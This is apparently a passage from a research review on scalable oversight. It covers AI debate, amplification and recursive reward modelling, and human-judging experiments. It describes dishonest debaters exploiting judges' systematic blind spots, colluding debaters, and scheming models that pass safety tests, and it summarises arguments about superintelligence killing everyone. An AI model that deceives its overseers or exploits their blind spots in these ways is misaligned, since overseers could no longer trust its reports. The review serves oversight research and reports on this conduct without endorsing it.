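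Besides stability, Irving says the guarantee requires Alice to know how to answer the claims correctly herself, a condition called *A-provability*. Without it, people could satisfy the stability condition by using an algebraic trick to rewrite a problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence. The two debaters also need similar abilities, and Irving expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob or a very different one. He suggests using the same model for both and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning.

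The drawback is that copies share blind spots. A debate between copies protects the judge from a flaw that Alice knows about and Bob could recognise. If neither copy can tell that the conclusion is wrong, Bob has no reason to give low estimates, and the judge will accept the conclusion.

Prover-estimator debate is therefore a partial answer. Irving, who helped design it, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

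### How much the judge has to read

A debate gives the judge two sides to read instead of one, which seems impractical for overseers who are already short of time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the transcript the judge needs to read. They define a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that is enough for the judge.

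The judge in a debate may need to read very little. Take a computation made of 1,048,576 simple logical operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob then uses 20 bits to identify one result that he says is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to what the judge must read.

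In general, if the computation has *s* operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique *cross-examination* and apply it to debate itself. Alice simulates all the work a thorough judge would have done with the transcript, Bob points to a step he claims is wrong, and the real judge checks only that step. They use this to prove that whenever a debate can efficiently decide a question about an input of *n* bits, the judge needs to read only some multiple of log *n* bits. This result can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on every bit of the input.

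But bits are an imperfect measure of human effort. The judge has to know what each operation was supposed to do, and someone has to turn an ordinary question into a computation with steps that a person can check. The theorem also gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover obfuscated arguments. Still, it weakens the objection that debate must take a lot of the judge's time. Even if a dishonest debater writes a million lines, the judge needs to look at very few of them, as long as an honest debater can find the bad one.

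### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge who reads 23 bits must read them correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes the case where the person checking sometimes makes mistakes. In its setup, the person questions a single model with no opponent. They accept a claim after it passes enough checks and reject it as soon as it fails one.

Suppose that a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check and that the person makes a mistake 5% of the time. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time. A true claim passes at least 95% of the time, provided the model always gives an adequate answer. The chances of passing every check are as follows:

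| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |
| 20 | Less than 0.001% | 36% |

More checks protect the person from false claims but also give true claims more chances to fail, and a reviewer who tires will make more mistakes on the twentieth check than on the first. Small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example about multiplying tables of numbers, five small random checks met the targets for both kinds of error, while repeating the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. The example's figures for human effort are assumptions, and the paper's simulations don't provide measured ones because they used a second AI model as the verifier.

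The guarantee also requires checks that a false claim will often fail, and these can be hard to find without an opponent. In one of the paper's examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule contains a conflict. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, the organiser has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it. In a debate, an opponent who had found the conflict could point to it.

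A majority vote of several judges can correct occasional mistakes if the judges err independently. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a debater can learn what they are and steer towards them. Suppose the judge in the expense audit is right about 1,023 of the claims and wrong about one, a taxi fare that he believes is against the rules. Alice reports 412 violations instead of 411 and always puts the extra one in the half that contains the taxi fare. Bob honestly follows the false count down to the taxi fare, where the judge rules for Alice. The judge is 99.9% accurate on individual claims, yet Alice can use this method to get the wrong verdict on the whole audit every time.

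*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win, a failure known as *judge hacking*. According to the paper, they also argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A jury would help in the audit if most of its members understood the rule about taxis, but it would not help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes.

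Irving and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2018. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. They suggested juries too, along with training judges and giving more weight to those who judge well. They also thought it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably and avoid using debate for those questions. That seems the most useful of these ideas, though it requires people to recognise their own blind spots.

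### Could the guarantees hold for superhuman systems?

Irving debated this subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They began by taking turns to state a belief while the other showed by the height of his hand how much he disagreed. According to the transcript published by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky's first belief was that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve "superalignment", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

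The pessimists' best argument is that the theorems show which strategy earns the higher payoff, but not that training produces a system whose goal is the payoff. Two debaters might collude instead of competing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably act as one even if people had set them against each other. He also argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a superhuman debater would need to find only one that suited its purpose.

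There may also be little time to learn from failures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that Go programs went from losing to every human professional to beating them all within about a year. If general ability grew that fast, researchers would have only a short time to test debate on systems slightly better than people before they had to rely on it for far better ones. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

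Irving accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI behaviour to change in kind around human level, so we may not be able to predict what comes next from experiments on current models. He said that people can argue for hours, while models lose accuracy after a few exchanges. He also said that no current oversight method definitely works at scale, and that AI development should slow down now.

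But Irving regards these facts as reasons to do more theory. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, but mathematicians can describe a debater with superhuman abilities and limited computing power and work out which protocols it could cheat. The work on obfuscated arguments supports him. Researchers found the problem with human debaters, modelled it mathematically and designed a protocol that avoids it under stated conditions, all before AI models could debate well enough to exploit it. His case doesn't depend on a complete proof of safety. If theory shows that one method fails against a known obstacle and another survives, developers know which to use.

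The theorems show that a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system under certain conditions, so a pessimist has to explain which condition will fail. Yudkowsky's answers are serious, because complexity theory explains little about a trained model's goals and better protocols can't remove every bias in the judge. Irving's programme looks strongest against failures that people can describe precisely, such as obfuscated arguments, but no comparable theorem covers a model that isn't trying to win the debate.

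Christiano, who helped to invent debate, is not confident either. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. People would then have to judge the AI systems' safety research, and Irving suspects they would be too lenient, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

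## What recursive oversight promises and where errors build up

If AI systems do safety research, someone will have to judge reports that are too long and technical for one person to check. Recursive oversight divides that judgment into pieces a person can manage. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page report concluding that a new blood-pressure drug is safe for people with kidney disease. An overseer has to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion, but she can't read the thousands of patient records behind it.

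### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. A person and several copies of a model answer a question together, and the model then learns to give their joint answer alone. One round on the drug report would go like this:

1. The overseer asks a smaller question that would help her, such as whether many patients dropped out of the trial.
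2. A copy of the model answers. She uses the answer to choose her next question, which goes to another copy.
3. After a fixed number of questions, she decides whether the evidence supports the report's conclusion.
4. Training teaches the model to predict her decision from the original question, without the steps in between.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering questions with access to a model M. The method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Each time M improves, so does Amp(M), which gives M something better to imitate.

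At first the model's answers are random, so the overseer can only settle questions she could have answered alone, such as whether a number in a table matches a patient's record. Once the model learns to answer those, she can have copies of it check many numbers at once and use their answers to judge a whole table. The model then learns to judge tables, then chapters, and eventually the report. Nobody has to read all of it, because the questions can get narrower until each depends on a few isolated facts.

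A person would take far too long to split every training question, so a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The second model needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The main model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a short program split the questions instead of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

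If everything goes well, the trained model approximates an enormous team of copies of the overseer. But it judges the report in a single step, perhaps by a quite different method, so the overseer can't trace its verdict back to parts that somebody checked. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore adds a safeguard in which Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the training target changes. That should catch some problems, but Amp(M) relies on M and may share its blind spots.

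### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted to train agents whose work people can't evaluate unaided. They start from a *reward model*, which learns from a person's ratings to predict how she would rate new work. Its predictions then serve as the reward when an agent is in training. In *recursive reward modelling*, agents trained this way on easier tasks help the person rate the next agent. For the drug report, there might be three of them:

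1. One agent learns to find the patient records behind a number. The overseer rates its work by opening the records.
2. A reviewing agent learns to assess one aspect of a report, such as the statistics. The overseer rates its reviews with help from the record-finding agent.
3. A writing agent learns to produce whole reports. The overseer rates them with the reviews in front of her.

Leike and colleagues compare recursive oversight to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below. As the hierarchy grows, the overseer does a smaller share of the checking.

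The method depends on work being easier to evaluate than to do. Leike and colleagues point out that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, since judging whether "safe" is the right answer may be as hard as working it out. They suggest also asking for an explanation, because reasons are usually easier to check than to find. The obfuscated arguments that caused early forms of debate to fail are an exception.

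Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. If the overseer forgets to assess something, a model that imitates her will copy the omission, but a model trained on reward may exploit it. For example, if no reviewer looks for liver damage, the writing agent can play it down without losing reward. Leike and colleagues therefore want an exhaustive list of things to assess, and suggest having one agent propose the list while another looks for gaps.

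### Which tasks can people split?

Both designs assume that a task can be split into parts people can judge, that judging those parts is enough to judge the whole, and that errors at one level don't cause errors at the next.

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task can help even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, without internal politics. Human organisations work under worse conditions and still routinely outperform individuals. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported early success with models that summarised books piece by piece.

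But splitting the work can hide a problem that is visible only when the parts are read together. Suppose page 12 of the drug report states that 60 patients with failing kidneys left the trial, and page 240 states that average kidney function held steady. Both statements are true, and a reviewer who saw either page alone would approve it. A reviewer who read both could see that the average may have held steady because the sickest patients left.

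Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish the loss of connections between parts from mistakes within a part and mistakes in combining good partial answers. Better models can reduce both kinds of mistake, but they can't restore a connection that the split removed. One of the paper's tasks is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker returns only the second-smallest number in its own section, the right answer may be lost, so each has to return its two smallest. Whoever splits the task must know what the final step will need, which is easy for a list of numbers but much harder for a drug trial.

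Models that read a whole text at once also make more mistakes as the text gets longer. In the same experiments, weaker models that each read one section often beat a stronger model that read the whole text. Splitting a 300-page report may therefore be better, even if it loses some connections between sections.

Splitting up a task can also leave out the question the overseer needs answered. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split up questions it was unsure about, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but accuracy fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about deception in conversations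 with an AI. The model had split those conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, so none of the parts covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

These results are rough. The science result rests on at most 15 questions, and the participants were not experts. The gain on long passages is weak evidence about human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people. But the failure on deception is worrying, since deception is one of the main things an overseer would want to find. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says it is still an open problem which tasks people can usefully split and how to keep the purpose of the oversight intact when they do.

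### How errors build up

Suppose judging the drug report takes 100 smaller judgments, each is wrong 1% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the whole judgment fails about 63% of the time.

Voting can fix this. If three independent judges vote on each point, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

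3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 100 points, the chance of failure drops to about 3%. Larger tasks need only a few more votes. With 1,000 points, a majority vote of three fails 26% of the time, but a majority vote of five fails 1% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Fresh copies of a small language model voted on every move until one option was three votes ahead, and the system finished without a mistake. The researchers calculated that the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. However, they had already divided the task into moves and told each copy the strategy, and every move had one right answer, none of which is true of most research reports.

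Shared errors weaken voting just as they weaken a second checker. If the judges always decide alike on some share of the points and independently on the rest, the 100-point judgment fails this often:

| Share of points on which the judges always decide alike | Failure rate with three judges per point | Lowest failure rate with any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Almost 0% |
| One tenth | 12% | 10% |
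| Half | 40% | 39% |
| All | 63% | 63% |

If the judges decide alike on half the points, most of the benefit of voting is gone.

Shared errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves until they discarded answers whose unusual length or bad formatting suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even then, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

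Safety engineers have the same problem when they install two different programs to do the same job. According to *Reasoning about the Reliability*, industrial experience with such pairs has still been good. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but it's hard to say how much safety it adds.

The failure rates in the table are too pessimistic in one way, because a mistake about one patient's record would rarely change the verdict on a drug. But they are based on a fixed error rate, which could rise from level to level in recursive oversight. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each level, because answering a harder question requires correct answers to several easier ones. In recursive reward modelling, a reviewer with a blind spot may train a writer to exploit it. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small mistakes lead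 to larger ones further up. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is safe, because the first agent is sound and each sound agent helps produce another.

### When the parts are matters of judgment

Bowkis and colleagues apply these worries to a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Under the plan, each generation of AI agents helps people research how to align the next. This research produces an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly overconfident even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

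They argue that some questions stay difficult however finely people split them. For instance, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Experts disagree about such questions, and nobody can settle them by giving a possibly misaligned system the chance to do serious harm. The drug report raises the same kind of question, because the overseer has to judge how much a six-month trial reveals about ten years of use. A reviewing agent can isolate that question for her, but she still has to answer it.

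The other part is how people combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how agents behave, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose the researchers start out believing there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, nearly a hundred times as high.

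An overseer who checked the papers one by one would find nothing wrong, because each reports its result accurately. The mistake is treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Comparing the papers in pairs could also miss it, because the results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing oversight method handles such dependence well. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, but here each part yields a probability, and those probabilities depend on one another.

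In an online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices only rose, and the estimates failed when prices fell. Another reader expected people to know that AI-written research is unreliable and to trust it less, so that millions of AI-written papers might persuade them no more than thousands of human ones would. That would make overconfidence less likely, but it would waste most of the research, and people would still have to guess how much to trust it.

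A third reader, who tests physical AI systems for a living, thought part of the problem is easier than it looks. Engineers can measure whether their tests covered the situations that matter, which replaces one sweeping judgment with many specific checks. The reader conceded that this does nothing about correlated evidence.

Yudkowsky had made a broader objection to Christiano's proposal years earlier, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He complained that each reply to one of his objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and that he had seen no concrete design that solved them all at once. For example, parts large enough to keep the connections may be too hard for people to judge, while small parts are easy to judge but lose connections and give errors more chances to occur.

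Bowkis and colleagues say splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That condition seems too weak if any error can spoil the result. Suppose an overseer who judges the drug report directly is wrong 30% of the time. If she splits it into ten parts with independent errors, her error rate on each part must be below about 3.5% for her to do better. With 100 parts, it must be below 0.4%. These limits are higher if many mistakes are harmless or if someone catches them before they reach the final verdict.

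Nobody yet knows how much easier the parts of safety research are to judge than the whole, or how strongly the errors in them are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI agents can accurately predict events that depend on one another. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the condensed version had kept.

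## Experiments in which people judge debates

Debate is easier to test on people than recursive oversight because a single debate is enough for a trial. In the usual design, a person chooses between two answers, and the experimenters know which one is right.

### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers mostly used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, because judges could not know the answers in advance. For each question, they kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. These experiments are now outdated as evidence about AI debaters, since the best model in them was GPT-4-Turbo, but later researchers have built on their designs.

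For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the story on screen, far too little time to read it. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the quotations, and for the rest they saw the story, quotations and arguments. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

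In that experiment the two sides wrote independently, so neither rebutted the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also picked the better half of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per decision. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, these figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7%, because more judges declined to answer. Under both payment schemes, the difference between judging with and without the arguments and rebuttals was not significant.

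Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. The judge decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy with a human consultant, who could write twice as much per turn as each debater.

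Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). This is fairly weak evidence that debate works better, especially because the researchers devised the consultancy condition four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A rule against stopping that early should easily fix this.

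When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges found the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a person did.

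Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the answers scored 60%. Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

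AI judges that could not see the story did worse than people. The best scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to run a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill. When both debaters were more persuasive, the judge was right more often, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made the judge right less often. A smaller test with human judges fits the result for debate, since they were less accurate when two weaker models were used as debaters than when GPT-4-Turbo was.

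This is the most encouraging finding from the early work because it suggests that debate might improve as AI systems do. It also suggests that a single persuasive adviser becomes more dangerous. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the second point, since true claims in its one-to-one conversations had a smaller advantage over false ones when an AI did the persuading than when a person did.

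### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer will often have opinions about the output under review, unlike someone judging a debate about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of their 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the pandemic and half were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judges answered before and after the debate.

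Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The ten-point gap between the final scores was significant (p < 0.01).

The researchers report that judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most from debate. These judges ended at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy (p < 0.01), while the sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%. The difference for sceptics was not significant. The main text gives p = 0.2 and a figure caption gives p < 0.01, but only the first is plausible with about 220 sessions per condition.

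Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. A consultant made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, but this difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, though not by much. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

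*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, reports 507 human decisions about ten scientific and technological developments. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, writing up to 100 words per turn. In one debate, the honest side argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the dishonest side argued that the government had only funded research and then given up because such aircraft didn't work. The honest side could point to Concorde, which entered service in 1976, but the instructions did not allow participants to look anything up.

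The results by group are below. The p-values compare accuracy before and after, except for the related question, where they compare the final score with guessing. All are adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
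| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The paper's main result is the first row, but people in the first three rows had all done the same thing by this point. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a benefit of about 10 percentage points instead of the first group's 16. The first group had started unusually low, which left more room for improvement. But the combined benefit is harder to dismiss as luck, because 58 people changed from wrong to right and only 25 changed from right to wrong.

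Consultancy also changed many people's minds, but 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73% (p < 0.001). This is a bad result for oversight, because an overseer would become more confident in the verdict without being more likely to be right.

A score of 58.6% is not much better than tossing a coin, and far below the 84% and 88% in the earlier experiments. The judges in those experiments had weeks or months of practice and could rely on verified quotations, whereas Carro and colleagues gave people a few hundred words on an unfamiliar subject and no way to check them. Many overseers in ordinary workplaces probably work in conditions between these two.

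### Several judges instead of one

Combining verdicts seems to help. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028).

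Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than the vote, since the same people gained about 13 points individually. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the data, so the result needs confirming with groups formed in advance. But it is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that confidence-weighted votes by up to six judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

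Discussing the debate did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after they talked with one another, and from 54.3% to 57.1% after they talked with two AI models (p = 1.0 for both). An organisation with three reviewers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them meet.

### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with mixed results:

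| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate and Gemma significantly less. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, although its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

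After the debate, every commercial model in the table was still right far more often than the human judges, although people improved more and the paper's title could suggest that they are the better judges. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little. To create more room for improvement, the researchers instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Debate then helped GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%, p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%, p < 0.001), but made no significant difference to the other commercial models. An instruction to hold a belief is a doubtful substitute for having one, particularly as the same prompt told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong reasons.

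Panels of AI judges improved after discussion only when their members differed. Seven judges drawn from several models, with different invented backgrounds, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1% (p = 0.13). Shared blind spots among the copies could explain this difference, though the invented backgrounds may also have contributed.

### Is it the debate or the evidence?

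When a judge cannot see the story, debate might help only because two people searching for quotations find more of the important ones than one would. If so, we learn little from these experiments about whether a weak judge can follow an argument between more capable debaters.

There is good evidence for this explanation. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where judges could glance at the story, quotations helped and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge with quotations only, arguments only, and both. It did best with quotations only and worst with arguments only, because dishonest debaters could mislead it more easily in their own words. Of 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. When judges of debates made mistakes, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

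But the amount of evidence can't fully explain why judges did better with debate. Michael and colleagues found that consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while debaters revealed only 3.5%. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the one passage that matters. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Judges can also treat an opponent's failure to attack a claim as evidence that the claim is true.

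So debate seems to be good at getting the right evidence in front of a judge. That is useful in itself, because an overseer with a 300-page report is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. But this also means the results should carry over best to work with sources that someone can quote and verify. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, pointing out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

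The experiment by Carro and colleagues had no hidden text, but it doesn't settle the question because the human judges knew little about the topics, so the debaters still supplied facts the judges lacked. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it provides missing information and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In all these experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. Michael and colleagues did this because it gives the judge the same even odds as a debate, and because it imitates the worst outcome of training on human approval, a model that argues well for its answer whether or not the answer is true.

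Fabien Roger objected in *Open consultancy*, a 2024 online post, that even a potentially scheming AI could be allowed to choose which answer to defend. If developers train it to be as convincing as possible, and true answers are easier to defend, it should choose the true answer. In a fair test, debate would then have to do better than open consultancy.

Khan, who led the 2024 experiment, replied that non-experts can't tell truth from falsehood by listening to one side. He said he could produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge hears both and can compare them.

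The data from Rahman and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters. Their judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant happened to defend the truth, and about 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Debate gave 70%. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right in a share *c* of cases, it would match debate when

0.84c + 0.37(1 − c) = 0.70

which gives a *c* of about 70%. A model that picks the right answer more often than that would be more useful as a lone adviser than as one of two debaters. The estimate is rough, because a model's mistakes would cluster on the harder claims, and judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would trust it more, including when it was wrong.

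The right comparison therefore depends on what the overseer is worried about. If the model is honest but makes mistakes, open consultancy is the fairer test, and debate may well do worse. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the story and asked it the questions, it scored 92.5%, better than people judging debates. If the model might be lying, its record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that it will stay honest, because it could tell the truth until it had something to gain by lying. The forced consultant is then a reasonable stand-in for the model when it lies. None of these experiments with human judges included open consultancy, so the ten-point advantages that Michael, Khan and Rahman found for debate are over an adviser who is wrong half the time.

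### Conditions the experiments lacked

Most of these debaters were not trained to win. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 drafts, and the later researchers only gave their models instructions. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, which makes them argue less forcefully for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. A model that had practised deceiving judges over thousands of debates might find strategies that these models never tried. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their human debaters, who did want to win, may also have missed the best dishonest strategies. Short exchanges about a story or a single fact also would not reveal obfuscated arguments.

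The questions also had known answers, and one of the two options was always right. Experimenters need this to score the judges, but it makes the task easier than real oversight. A person reviewing a research plan may face two bad options, or a question on which experts disagree. The known answers were not always reliable. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistakes in debates to faulty questions, and no experts in the relevant fields checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote.

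Finally, the debaters were not far more capable than the judges. They had read a story the judge had not, or knew facts the judge had never come across. People who read the QuALITY stories without a time limit answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, and anyone can look up the facts about Concorde. If a debater reasoned far better than people do, the judge might see all the evidence and still be unable to tell which side it supports.

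## Experiments in which people check AI work, with and without AI help

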